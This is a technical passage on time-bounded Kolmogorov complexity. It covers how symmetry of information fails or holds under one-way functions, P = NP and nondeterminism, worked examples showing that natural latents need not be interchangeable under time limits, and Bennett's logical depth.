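Stating the primes first and then their product N takes about 4,080 bits, which matches the joint description, but stating N first and then the primes takes at least 4,180. Knowing the primes saves nearly all of the 4,080 bits needed to describe N, while knowing N saves at most about 3,980 of the bits needed to describe the primes.

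Faster factoring would narrow this gap. Lee and Romashchenko point out that one can factor an n-bit number in 2^O(√n) steps, so factoring alone can't force an error much larger than √n. They consider it "not implausible" that the rule holds in polynomial time with an error of some small fraction of n.

### What P = NP or one-way functions would imply

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If P = NP, finding a solution is never much harder than checking one. Longpré and Watanabe showed in 1995 that, in that case, symmetry of information would hold under polynomial time limits.

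The reason is that the counting proof requires a search for partners. Checking that two strings are partners is quick given the short program that prints both, because one can simply run it. Finding partners is therefore an NP search problem. If P = NP, algorithms can find partners and estimate their number in polynomial time, which is enough for a version of the counting argument. Goldberg and Kabanets, in *A Simpler Proof of the Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Polynomial Hierarchy*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaker assumption that NP problems are easy on average.

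In the other direction, Longpré, with Mocas in 1993 and with Watanabe in 1995, showed that symmetry of information fails for polynomial time limits if one-way functions exist. Oliveira's *Asymmetry of Information, Cryptography, and Complexity Lower Bounds* (2026) explains the argument for the simplest case, in which the one-way function f gives every n-bit string a different n-bit output. If x is a random n-bit string and y = f(x), describing the pair takes about n bits, because y is quick to compute from x. Describing y alone also takes about n bits, because y is as random as x. If symmetry holds with error e, this leaves only about e bits for describing x given y. Trying every program of that length would then recover x in about 2^e attempts.

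If e is c log n, then 2^e is n^c, so the search takes polynomial time and f is not one-way. If inverting f takes 2^√n steps, e must be at least about √n. The harder f is to invert, the larger the error in the rule must be.

If P = NP, symmetry of information holds under polynomial time limits. Nobody has proved that it fails, because such a proof would also prove that P differs from NP.

They also leave a gap, because P might differ from NP even if one-way functions don't exist. Longpré and Mocas asked whether a failure of the rule would be enough to construct a one-way function. In *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) proved that it is enough, for a suitable version of the rule. They use a measure called pK^t, which assumes a shared random string. A string x has pK^t of at most k if, for at least two thirds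 of the possible random strings r, some k-bit program can read r and print x within t steps.

The theorem concerns pairs (x, y) that a polynomial-time process generates at random. One-way functions exist if and only if, for some such process, symmetry of information for pK^t fails by more than a logarithmic amount on a noticeable share of the pairs. Under a standard assumption that fast algorithms gain little from random bits, pK^t is close to K^t, so the theorem also applies to ordinary programs.

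The harder direction is to show that without one-way functions the rule holds for most pairs. The process that generates the pairs can be treated as a function from random bits to a pair. Without one-way functions, an algorithm can usually work backwards from y to random bits that could have produced it. This gives access to P(x|y), the probability of each x given y, and x then has a quick description of about log2(1/P(x|y)) bits. Describing y takes about log2(1/P(y)) bits. These lengths add up to about log2(1/P(x,y)), and for most pairs no description is much shorter than that, even with unlimited time.

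Hirahara and colleagues also prove a stronger statement using slightly looser, quasi-polynomial time limits of the form 2^((log n)^c). If every function computable in polynomial time can be inverted within such a limit, then for most pairs (x, y) from a quick process, the shortest quick description of x given y is almost as short as the shortest one with no time limit. Nobody could then broadcast an encrypted stream that used a short key and still looked random to Bob, as the current one does.

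### A failure that needs no assumptions

Symmetry of information fails for Levin complexity, Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, whether or not one-way functions exist. Ronneburger first proved this in *Kolmogorov complexity and derandomization* (2004). Oliveira gives the error as proportional to n, which is the largest possible order of magnitude.

The proof uses strings that only a very long search can find. The search runs every program of length l < n for 2^(n−l) steps. This takes about n × 2^n steps and produces every string whose Kt is below n. There are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so at least one n-bit string never appears. Let x be the first missing n-bit string in alphabetical order. Then Kt(x) is at least n.

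If we repeat the search but give every program x as an input, and call the first missing string y, then Kt(y|x) is at least n. The two separate descriptions therefore total at least 2n bits. But a single short program can carry out both searches. It needs to contain little more than the number n, and it runs for about 2n × 2^n steps, whose logarithm is only slightly more than n. For n = 1,000, the separate descriptions total at least 2,000 bits, while the joint one takes little more than 1,000.

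The joint description has a low Kt because Kt counts only the logarithm of the running time. Two searches of 2^1000 steps take 2^1001 steps together, so doing both adds only one bit more than doing one. Two separate descriptions would each include 1,000 bits for time.

The result doesn't settle the question for polynomial deadlines, because the program that finds both strings takes more than 2^1000 steps and so doesn't count as a description under such a deadline. For all anyone knows, the shortest descriptions that meet the deadline take about 1,000 bits for x, 1,000 for y given x, and 2,000 for the pair, as the rule requires. With no deadline, or with a sufficiently long exponential one, the search time adds nothing to the description length, so all three descriptions take only a few dozen bits and the rule still holds. The counterexample works only for a measure that allows exponentially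 long searches and adds the logarithm of their running time to the description length.

### Randomized programs

Many fast algorithms use random bits, which raises the question of whether the rule also fails for rKt, a measure that allows randomized programs that output the string with a probability of at least two thirds. Ronneburger's method doesn't carry over because a randomized search can only estimate rKt, and a string near the threshold may pass in one run and fail in the next. The first missing string may therefore differ from run to run, so the program may not output any one string with the required probability.

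In February 2026, Hu and colleagues found another way to show that symmetry of information fails. They assume that it holds for rKt with error e, and prove that rKt would then be easier to estimate than is possible.

Suppose a string is split into two halves, and the best program for the first half takes 2^300 steps while the best program for the second half, given the first, takes 2^400. Measured separately, these running times add 300 and 400 bits to the rKt of the halves. A program that runs both takes only slightly more than 2^400 steps, so its running time adds about 400 bits, or 300 fewer than the separate total. In general, this reduction is the logarithm of the shorter running time. But if symmetry of information holds with error e, the reduction can't exceed about 2e plus a logarithmic term, so at least one half must have a program that runs in roughly 2^(2e) steps. Splitting the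 slower half again, and repeating this about log n times, gives a fast program for every piece. Together these form a fast program for the whole string that is at most O(e log n) bits longer than the string's rKt.

The rule also makes such a program easy to find. Let π be the fast program for x. Since π quickly produces x, describing π and x together takes hardly more bits than describing π alone, which takes about as many bits as describing x. By the rule, describing π given x takes only O(e log n) bits. An algorithm can therefore run all programs of that length on x, treat their outputs as candidates for π, and test whether each candidate prints x. The shortest one that passes gives an estimate of rKt(x). The procedure takes 2^O(e log n) steps.

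If e were a power of log n, this algorithm would run in quasi-polynomial time. But Oliveira proved in 2019 that no randomized quasi-polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish strings of very low rKt from strings whose rKt is at least n − 1. So for every constant c, there are infinitely many lengths n at which the rule fails by more than (log n)^c on some pair of strings.

The converse also holds. Ignoring factors that are powers of log n, the rule has an error of at most e exactly when a randomized algorithm can estimate rKt to within e bits in about 2^e steps. Hu and colleagues present this as the first exact characterization of the rule's standard form for a time-bounded measure.

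The proven error for rKt is still far smaller than the linear error for Kt. In June 2026, Oliveira listed proving an error of n^ε for any ε > 0 as an open problem. By the equivalence, such a proof would require a stronger lower bound on the time needed to estimate rKt.

Hu and colleagues do obtain a linear error when every program also receives an extra string w, which may be much longer than x and y. For some constant ε > 0, there are cases in which

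rKt(x,y|w) < rKt(y|w) + rKt(x|y,w) − εn.

They also show that estimating rKt(x|w) takes time exponential in the length of x, even for algorithms allowed any polynomial amount of time in the length of w. Trying all short programs also takes exponential time, so the bound is close to the best possible.

None of this yields a one-way function, because the failing pairs may be rare and hard to produce. In *One-Way Functions and pKt Complexity*, Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira had shown that one-way functions exist if and only if there is a single polynomial-time process that generates pairs for which, for every constant C, the rule for pKt fails by more than C log n on a noticeable share of outputs. Here pKt is the version of Levin's measure with a shared random string.

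The result of Hu and colleagues comes close. They prove that for every C, some polynomial-time process generates pairs on which the rule fails by C log n with probability at least 1/n^k, for some constant k and infinitely many n. This holds for both rKt and pKt. But the process depends on C, and the time needed to generate a pair grows with C. An error of C log n also corresponds to only about n^C attempts in the search for x, which is still polynomial. A one-way function has to withstand every polynomial-time attack, so a single process would have to work for all values of C.

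### Programs that may guess

The primes example depends on the factors being hard to find, though they are easy to check. A program that may guess p and q and check that their product is N can specify the factors in very few bits. In *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, posted in October, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the rule holds for such programs.

Their basic measure, nKt, is like Kt except that the program also receives a string of guesses. At least one string must lead it to output x, and every other string must lead it to output x or a failure symbol. The program therefore specifies x uniquely, but an ordinary computer may have to try an enormous number of strings to recover it.

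When these programs can also use randomness, the rule holds on average, and the proof needs no assumptions. For one randomized version of nKt and any polynomial-time process that generates pairs, the error is at most a constant times log n plus log k, with probability at least 1 − 1/k. Lee and Romashchenko had found in 2005 that a version of the rule holds for most pairs in any set in NP when programs only have to recognise a string and can use both guesses and random bits. So for pairs that fast processes generate, the asymmetry in ordinary time-limited complexity comes from having to search for something that would be easy to check.

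The worst pairs are less well understood. If the rule held for all pairs in a randomized version of nKt, with an error of at most a power of log n, then no fast randomized algorithm could solve all NP problems, which nobody has yet proved. But if it held for nKt with only a logarithmic error, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly powerful classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists expect the hierarchy not to collapse, so Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the rule probably fails. They also prove, without assumptions, that it fails for nKt when the programs receive an extra string, even if an error of up to a power of log n is allowed.

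This asymmetry must have a different source, since guessing removes the usual obstacle to inverting a function. It may come from the kind of saving in Ronneburger's proof, where one program does two long searches with little more complexity than one search would require. His argument does not apply directly to nKt. To check that a program never outputs two different strings, the search would have to try all the program's possible guesses, which may be up to 2^n bits long, and this would take doubly exponential time.

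### Where the hardness assumptions stand

Researchers have not settled P versus NP or whether one-way functions exist, so they also don't know whether symmetry of information holds under polynomial time limits. Most expect it to fail because they believe one-way functions exist.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't change this, but it limits how hard some one-way functions can be. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that counts the solutions of an n-variable 3-SAT formula in 2^o(n) time, meaning that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

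Suppose a circuit with 10n logic gates computes a function f. Inverting f on an output y reduces to solving a formula with one variable for each of the n input bits and one for each gate. A few short clauses per gate require its output to be correct for its inputs, and further clauses require the final outputs to equal y. Every solution contains an input that f maps to y. The formula has 11n variables, so the new algorithm can tell in 2^o(n) steps whether a solution exists, and it can find one by fixing the variables one at a time. The same argument works for any constant in place of 10, so no function computed by circuits of linear size can take 2^(εn) steps to invert, for any fixed ε > 0.

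For such a function, Longpré and Watanabe's argument can no longer prove an error proportional to n. It could still prove one of n^0.9, because the new algorithm is consistent with a function that takes 2^(n^0.9) steps to invert. The exponent also shrinks only slightly at realistic sizes. OpenAI's version of the algorithm reportedly runs in 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, so the exponent for a formula with a million variables is still about 970,000, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants.

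The limit does not apply to functions with larger circuits. A circuit with n log n gates gives a formula with more than n log n variables, and for large n an algorithm with that running time would take longer on it than trying all 2^n inputs. One-way functions that take exponential time to invert may therefore still exist, along with pairs of strings for which the rule fails by a fixed fraction of n under polynomial time bounds.

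## What time limits do to theorems about shared latents

According to the theorem for strings, if the customer and the bartender each find a natural latent, short programs convert one latent into the other. A specific step in its proof relies on symmetry of information.

### The proof in three lines

Let Λ mediate between x1 and x2, and let Λ' be a string that short programs can find in either of them. The theorem says that K(Λ'|Λ) is small. Ignoring logarithmic terms and the errors in the two conditions, the proof is:

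1. K(x1|Λ) ≥ K(Λ'|Λ) + K(x1|Λ,Λ'), and the same holds for x2.
2. Therefore K(Λ) + K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) ≥ K(Λ'|Λ) + [K(Λ) + K(Λ'|Λ) + K(x1|Λ,Λ') + K(x2|Λ,Λ')].
3. The left side is about K(x1,x2), because Λ mediates. The bracket is at least K(x1,x2), because it is the length of one possible description of the pair. So K(Λ'|Λ) ≈ 0.

The idea is that anything in Λ' but not in Λ would be in both x1 and x2, so the shortest description that starts with Λ would have to include it twice. Including it only once would make the description shorter, which contradicts its being the shortest.

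Only line 1 uses the hard half of the chain rule, whose proof requires an exhaustive search. Since a short program finds Λ' in x1, describing x1 given Λ takes about as many bits as describing x1 and Λ' together. The hard half is the claim that one can state Λ' first and then x1 without wasting any bits. Lines 2 and 3 need only addition and the easy half, whose proof runs one program after another.

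*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* gives a longer proof and starts from a different form of redundancy. It requires Λ' to be the first part of a near-shortest program for each observable. It then applies the chain rule in both orders to show that one can find Λ' in the observable. Let Y be a near-shortest program for X. Describing Y and then X takes about K(X) bits, since Y prints X. Describing X and then Y takes K(X) + K(Y|X) bits. The two totals must agree, so K(Y|X) ≈ 0.

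### Readable and generative redundancy

We call a string a bounded natural latent if it meets the mediation and redundancy conditions with K^t in place of K. This is a working definition, not an established term. We also assume t is large enough that a modest polynomial increase in it would hardly change any of the lengths involved. Such an increase allows time to run several programs in turn or to emulate another reasoner's computer.

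The definition has two versions, because redundancy can now mean two different things:

- Λ is *readable* if K^t(Λ|xi) ≈ 0 for each observable, so a short, quick program computes Λ from x1 and another computes it from x2.
- Λ is *generative* if K^t(Λ) + K^t(xi|Λ) ≈ K^t(xi) for each observable, so some near-shortest quick description of xi begins with Λ.

Without a time limit the two are equivalent, but the proof in either direction uses the hard half of the chain rule.

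In the encrypted weather broadcast, the key is generative but not readable. Let x1 be Monday's stream and x2 be Tuesday's. The key is generative because the best quick description of either day's stream includes it. It isn't readable because Bob can't compute it from either stream. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* draws a similar distinction between whether a short description exists and whether an efficient algorithm can find it.

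Even under the time limit, a readable latent that mediates is also generative. One quick way to describe the pair is to give the shortest quick description of x1, read Λ from x1, and use Λ to describe x2. This takes K^t(x1) + K^t(x2|Λ) bits. Because Λ mediates, no quick description of the pair can be much shorter than K^t(Λ) + K^t(x1|Λ) + K^t(x2|Λ). Subtracting K^t(x2|Λ) from both totals shows that K^t(Λ) + K^t(x1|Λ) is at most about K^t(x1), which is the generative condition.

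The examples below are worked out from these definitions, not taken from a published source. They use a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that maps the set of n-bit strings one-to-one onto itself. If s is a random n-bit string, so is f(s), and each takes about n bits to describe.

Suppose n is 1,000 and the deadline t is 2^40 steps. Let f be an idealised permutation, picked at random from all those on 1,000-bit strings. A program can look up f(x) for any string x in one step, but has no other access to f. The only way to find s from f(s) is then to try inputs. Together, programs of up to b bits can try about 2^(b+41) inputs before the deadline, so b must be about 960 for them to cover most of the 2^1000 possibilities. A program of about that length is also enough, since it can contain the first 960 bits of s and try all 2^40 endings. So K^t(s|f(s)) is about 960 bits, or n − log t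 in general.

### Example A: latents that are not interchangeable

Let x1 = (f(s), r1) and x2 = (f(s), r2), where s, r1 and r2 are random strings of 1,000 bits. x1 and x2 are like two documents that carry the same code, f(s), computed from a secret s.

Alice uses s as her latent and Bob uses f(s). Either latent lets us describe the pair in 3,000 bits (1,000 for the latent and 1,000 each for r1 and r2) and a single document in 2,000 bits. No description that can be decoded by the deadline is noticeably shorter, so both latents mediate and are generative. Alice can compute Bob's latent from hers in one step, but a program that computes hers from his by the deadline must be about 960 bits long. The equivalence theorem therefore fails for generative latents.

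Alice and Bob could still order drinks from each other. If Bob makes a new item (f(s), r3), Alice can apply f to s and recognise the item as the same kind. But Bob can't use anything Alice says about s itself. If her model predicts something from the first bit of s, he can only guess that bit.

The readable version of the definition accepts f(s) and rejects s, because no short, quick program can compute s from either document.

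### Example B: a latent that disappears

Let x1 = s and x2 = f(s). With unlimited time, each string determines the other, and both s and f(s) are natural latents.

With the deadline, s still mediates and is still generative, because 1,000 bits describe s and f(s) can be computed quickly from it. But s is not readable from x2. The string f(s) is readable from both observables, but it doesn't mediate, because stating f(s) and then s takes 1,000 + 960 = 1,960 bits, when 1,000 are enough for the pair.

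No other string can be both readable and mediating. Suppose a short, quick program can compute Λ from f(s).

- Describing Λ and then f(s) takes at least about n bits, because f(s) alone takes that many.
- Describing s given Λ takes at least about K^t(s|f(s)) bits. Otherwise one could compute Λ from f(s) and then get s from Λ more cheaply than the best program allows.

A description of the pair that starts with Λ therefore takes at least n + K^t(s|f(s)) bits, while the pair can be described in only n bits. A reasoner who accepts only readable latents finds no latent here, even though x2 can be computed quickly from x1.

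The same is true of the two 2,048-bit primes and their product N. The primes are generative but not readable from N. N is readable from the primes but doesn't mediate, and the gap is at least about 100 bits if factoring is as hard as assumed earlier.

### Example C: a shared value that the mediator omits

Let f and g be two unrelated idealised permutations that programs can evaluate but not run backwards. Let y be a random 1,000-bit string, and let s1 and s2 be the strings for which f(s1) = g(s2) = y. The observables are x1 = s1 and x2 = s2.

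A quick program can compute y from either observable, so y is readable. With unlimited time, y is also a natural latent. Without a time limit, the pair takes only 1,000 bits to describe, because s1 determines y and y determines s2.

With the deadline, the shortest description of the pair is about 1,920 bits. A program can compare at most about 2^40 values of f with 2^40 values of g, which gives 2^80 comparisons, each with a 2^-1000 chance of a match. Together, all the programs of up to b bits therefore find at most about 2^(b+80−1000) matching pairs. There are 2^1000 matching pairs, so b must be about 1,920 before programs can produce most of them.

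Describing s1 and s2 separately takes 2,000 bits, only 80 more than describing them together, so the empty string mediates between them to within 80 bits. But y contains 1,000 bits that no program can compute from the empty string, however long it runs, so a mediator no longer determines every readable latent.

One could object that s1 and s2 are related, since Bob's laptop can quickly compute f(s1) and g(s2) and check that they match, which would almost never happen for unrelated strings. K^t doesn't capture this relation because no fast program can use the match to shorten the description by much. This counts against using K^t alone to decide what two observables share.

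Example C also needs an unusual source of data. With idealised permutations, finding one matching pair takes around 2^500 steps, so no quick process could have produced the observables. A real process could produce them quickly with a secret key that runs g backwards, but a description of the pair could then include the key. With a 300-bit key, describing the pair would take about 1,300 bits, and the empty string would miss mediation by about 700 bits. Examples A and B don't have this problem, because anyone who starts from s can produce their data quickly.

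### Latents that pass every test and still differ

A variation on example C shows that the theorem still fails if we accept only latents that are readable and mediate, even though such latents are also generative.

Let x1 and x2 be 2,000-bit strings, and let P1 and P2 be idealised permutations of such strings that everyone can run quickly in both directions. Choose x1 and x2 at random, subject to two conditions:

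- x1 and x2 have the same first half, which we can call the colour.
- P1(x1) and P2(x2) have the same first half, which we can call the strength.

Colour and strength are both readable. The customer can describe the pair in 3,000 bits by stating the colour and then the other half of each string. The bartender also needs 3,000 bits, stating the strength and the other halves of P1(x1) and P2(x2) and then running the permutations backwards. There are about 2^2000 suitable pairs, and by the same counting argument as before, the shortest quick description takes about 2,920 bits. Colour and strength therefore both mediate to within 80 bits.

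Yet the colour provides almost no information about the strength, even to someone with unlimited time. If the customer points at a drink, the bartender can make another of the same strength, but it will almost certainly be the wrong colour. Natural latents should prevent this misunderstanding.

Two unlimited reasoners would avoid it, because each would use the colour and the strength together. With a time limit, that combination is readable but doesn't mediate. Stating both takes 2,000 bits, and describing each string then takes about 960 more, because it takes a long search to find a string with a given colour and strength.

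The table gives each gap in bits, for n = 1,000 and a deadline of 2^40 steps. "Excess" is how many bits longer a description that starts with the latent is than the shortest quick description. Where the figures for the two observables differ, the table gives the larger one.

| Example | Latent | Excess for the pair | Excess for one observable | Bits needed to compute the latent from an observable |
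|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| A | f(s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | s | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| B | f(s) | 960 | 960 | 0 |
| C | Empty string | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| C | y | 1,000 | 960 | 0 |
| Variation on C | Colour | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Variation on C | Strength | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Variation on C | Colour and strength | 1,000 | 960 | 0 |

### What an ordinary one-way permutation guarantees

An ordinary one-way permutation guarantees much less. In examples A and B, with a polynomial deadline, it guarantees only that, for any constant c, the gap K^t(s|f(s)) exceeds c log n for most s once n is large enough. If the gap were smaller, an attacker could invert f by trying all the short programs, as in Longpré and Watanabe's argument.

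*Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proves a related result for programs that use random bits and for functions that may send several inputs to the same output. If symmetry of information held for most pairs (x, f(x)), one could invert f. The proof treats each pair as if the output were drawn first and x were then picked at random from the inputs that produce it. A bound that holds for most pairs must then, for a typical output, hold for most of the inputs that produce it.

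The theorem for strings already allows an error of order log n, so the guaranteed gap is only just large enough to break it.

Example C and its variation depend on the idealised permutations, because it is not enough for f and g to be one-way. If f and g were the same permutation, s1 and s2 would be the same string. Cryptographers sometimes assume that no quick algorithm can find any pair with f(s1) = g(s2). Under that assumption, the pair takes more than n + c log n bits for every constant c, but it might still take far fewer than 2n, and then the empty string would not mediate.

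### What the probabilistic theorem still promises

Wentworth and Lorell proved their theorem for random variables, not programs, so no time limit can make it false. In example A, the theorem guarantees that a function from f(s) to s exists, but not that Bob can compute it. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when one agent can translate another's concepts, for example between humans and AI systems. A function that nobody can compute is of little use for that.

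Hirahara and colleagues identify a related difference between probabilities and quick descriptions. If a quick process outputs x with probability P(x), then x has a quick description of about log2(1/P(x)) bits, given a shared random string. But if one-way functions exist, this fails when the probability and the description are both conditional on another string. In example A, s has probability 1 given f(s), so the formula gives zero bits, but the shortest quick description of s given f(s) takes about 960 bits.

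The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in this agreement. Suppose X1 and X2 are the two halves of a pseudorandom generator's million-bit output. Alice knows the data come from the generator and uses its 256-bit seed as her latent. Either half determines the seed. Bob models the data as coin flips and uses an empty latent. No quick test can distinguish his predictions from hers, but his latent doesn't determine her seed. The theorem would be false if it required only that no quick test could distinguish their predictions.

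It becomes true again if Alice's latent must be readable. This version also follows directly from the definitions. Suppose quick programs h1 and h2 compute her latent from X1 and X2 respectively, so that h1(X1) = h2(X2), and suppose the observables in Bob's model are independent given his latent. Checking whether h1(X1) = h2(X2) is a quick test, so the two values must almost always match in Bob's model too. As with the dice that always match, values that are independent given Bob's latent can do this only if his latent fixes them both.

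This version can also give Bob a usable translation. He generates an imaginary X1 from his latent and runs h1 on it, and the output is almost always Alice's latent. To do this, he must be able to infer his latent from the data and generate observations from it, both quickly. The examples are consistent with this result. In example A, the readable latent f(s) is Bob's, and Alice can translate her s into it. The result doesn't guarantee a translation from f(s) back to s, because s is not readable. In example C, the model with an empty latent fails the test of whether f(X1) = g(X2), so it doesn't agree with Alice's model in the required sense.

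### When the theorem for strings returns

If P = NP, symmetry of information holds for polynomial time limits with a logarithmic error, and the three-line proof works again, but with longer time limits. The rule compares a joint description that runs in t steps with separate descriptions that may take p(t) steps, for some polynomial p, so Λ must mediate even when the joint description has this extra time. A short program then computes Λ' from Λ in polynomial time. This is possible in example A because f is no longer one-way.

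The theorem holds for typical data under a weaker assumption, that one-way functions don't exist. The rule for pK^t (the version with a shared random string) then holds for most outputs of any quick process. If a quick process generates x1, x2, Λ and Λ' together, the proof works for most of its outputs.

The theorem holds without any assumption when the limit is on memory instead of time, because the chain rule then holds if programs are allowed a little extra memory. In example A, a program can recover s from f(s) by trying every string in turn, which takes little memory.

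All three examples also fail if programs may guess. Given f(s), such a program can guess s and check it, so s and f(s) become interchangeable in example A and both mediate in example B. In example C, a program can contain s1 and guess s2, so the pair takes about 1,000 bits. As a result, y mediates and the empty string no longer does. But this kind of equivalence would mean only that Bob could check a correct translation if someone gave him one.

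Even this is not a general guarantee. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* describes an oracle (a black box that every program may query) under which symmetry of information fails for several measures, including some that allow guessing. So no proof that works for every oracle can establish symmetry of information for those measures.

### Measures that are efficient to compute

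In a comment on *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at CORAL, asked whether the result carries over to "efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity" that she had recently invented. K^t isn't known to be one of these, since computing it is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

She described her measures as "still unpublished", and they appear to remain so. Her list of posts, as of May 2026, contains nothing on them. The newest entry, from June 2025, announces a paper on ambiguous online learning. The Manifund funding proposal *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA* describes a plan to find a better measure of simplicity than K by building on her recent work on "frugal compositional languages". It cites no paper and does not specify whether these languages are connected to the measures in her comment.

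Kosoy also suggested a way to construct natural latents for strings. A complex program Λ that halts on every input runs on several random strings, and its outputs are the observables. She guessed that Λ would be natural with high probability. Her guess needs a further condition, even without a time limit. For instance, a program might copy its input unless the input equals one particular 1,000-bit string. The program is complex because it contains that string, but its outputs will almost never reveal it.

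With a time limit, a latent may not be readable even if the outputs determine the program. If Λ encrypts its input with a built-in key, it can be generative without being readable, as in the weather broadcast. A readable latent would require a program that a learner can quickly reconstruct from its outputs.

Even without knowing Kosoy's measures, one can work out a constraint on them. Suppose a measure M had all three of these properties:

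- M satisfies symmetry of information with a logarithmic error.
- M(y|x) is small whenever a short, quick program computes y from x.
- M(y|x) is small only when such a program exists.

If M also assigns about n bits to a random n-bit string s, then M(s) and M(f(s)) are both about n. Since f(s) adds almost nothing to s, the chain rule implies that M(s|f(s)) is at most a constant times log n. By the third property, a short, fast program would then compute s from f(s), so trying all the short programs would invert f. Therefore, if one-way permutations exist, no measure can have all these properties.

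A measure could avoid this by allowing fewer operations. For example, if programs could apply only linear operations to strings of bits, they could not compute a function such as f. A standard method for solving linear equations can undo any reversible linear operation quickly, so latents found this way would be easy to translate. But the measure would miss any regularity that requires a non-linear computation.

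## Logical depth and regularities that are slow to compute

The encrypted weather broadcast has a short description that runs in seconds but is hard for Bob to find. Other data have a short description that is easy to state but takes too long for a limited reasoner to run. Regularities this slow to compute can give limited reasoners a natural latent that unlimited reasoners lack.

### Running time and significance

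Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure how much computation the most plausible explanation of an object requires. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes his tentative first definition, the running time of the object's shortest program. This running time is an unstable measure because a program a few bits longer may be far faster. The usual definition therefore includes a significance level, s. The logical depth of x at level s is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest.

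The million-bit string with three programs, from the first section, shows how depth depends on the level. Its shortest program has 200 bits and takes 2^80 steps, so its depth at a level of 100 bits is 2^80. At a level of 5,000 bits, the 5,000-bit program also qualifies, and the depth falls to 2^30. At a level of a million bits, a program that contains the whole string and prints it also qualifies, and the depth falls to 2^20.

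A random string is shallow because a program that simply quotes it is close to its shortest description and runs fast. A string of a million zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A deep string has a short description, but every description nearly that short takes a long time to run. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, contrast a random string with one that states a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The second is much harder to construct.

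Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, treats the programs that print an object as explanations of it. He calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. He interprets those s bits as ad hoc assumptions. Explaining the million-bit string with a program that quotes it means accepting nearly all of its bits as coincidences, although a 200-bit program would explain them.

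The encrypted broadcast is shallow by either definition, because a program that contains the key prints it quickly. Bennett uses a separate term, "cryptic", for an object whose near-shortest program is hard to compute from the object itself.

### The slow growth law

Bennett's slow growth law holds that a fast deterministic process never turns a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process does so only with low probability.

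The definition in terms of compressible programs makes this easy to prove. Suppose x has a fast program p that is compressible by at most s bits, and a short program F quickly turns x into y. Then running p followed by F quickly prints y. Since the combined program contains p, it is compressible by at most about s bits plus the length of F. So y also has a fast explanation with few ad hoc assumptions, which means it is shallow too.

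If F flips coins, the program for y must include the results. Random flips can rarely be compressed, so the chance that they add k bits of significance is about 2^-k. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives another direct proof of the law, using probabilities instead of program lengths.

Bennett gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient, which a single bacterium can turn into a bacterial culture. Without the bacterium, the second law of thermodynamics would still permit the change, but the slow growth law makes it very unlikely to happen quickly. The bacterium already contains evidence of a long evolution, and copying it adds little depth.

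### Depth in bits

Logical depth is a number of steps, which is awkward to compare with description lengths. In 2006, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, proposed a simpler measure, the difference

K^t(x) − K(x).

This computational depth is the number of extra bits a description needs if it must run within t steps. It is close to zero for random strings, whose shortest descriptions are long with or without the time limit, and for trivial strings, whose shortest descriptions are short either way. With a limit of 2^40 steps, the million-bit string has a computational depth of 5,000 − 200 = 4,800 bits.

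One can also read the difference as a disagreement about probabilities. If an unlimited reasoner gives each string x a prior probability of about 2^-K(x), and a limited one gives it about 2^-K^t(x), then the unlimited reasoner considers a string with a depth of 20 bits about a million times more probable than the limited one does.

Antunes, Fortnow and their co-authors use depth to describe which inputs can be hard for an algorithm. If inputs are drawn with the limited reasoner's probabilities, an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average exactly when its running time on each input is at most exponential in the sum of the input's depth and the logarithm of its length. Such an algorithm can therefore be very slow only on deep inputs.

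In the January post *Computational Depth*, Fortnow (2026) recalls that the measure began with a question about useful information. Simple strings contain little information, while random strings contain a lot that nobody needs, since anyone can generate it by flipping coins. Bennett's definition addressed the same concern but was hard to work with. Fortnow counts 90 citations of the original paper, 50 of them since 2020, as interest has grown in how hard complexity measures are to compute. He hopes the idea will also help explain machine learning, which he pictures as removing randomness from data and leaving the structure.

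Computational depth is simpler than Bennett's logical depth but lacks some of its guarantees. *Feasible Depth* notes that not every version of computational depth obeys a slow growth law. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) proves, under standard hardness assumptions, that no efficient process can increase a string's computational depth, and shows that some such assumption is necessary.

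### A latent that exists only under a deadline

Suppose a limited reasoner can use only descriptions that run within 2^40 steps. Let d be the first 1,000-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than 1,000 bits prints within 2^10,000 steps. Such a string exists because there are more 1,000-bit strings than programs shorter than 1,000 bits, the same kind of counting argument as in Ronneburger's proof about Levin complexity. The proof below needs the 2^10,000-step limit, which is much longer than the reasoner's.

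A short program can find d by the same kind of exhaustive search. The search takes around 2^11,000 steps, but the program only has to contain the procedure and the numbers 1,000 and 10,000. Suppose it is 100 bits long. For a general length n, K(d) is about log n, while K^t(d) is about n because no fast program is shorter than one that quotes d.

Now let x1 = (d, r1) and x2 = (d, r2) be two records that both contain d, where r1 and r2 are random 1,000-bit strings. The table gives approximate description lengths in bits.

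| What the program must output | No time limit | Deadline of 2^40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| d | 100 | 1,000 |
| x1 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
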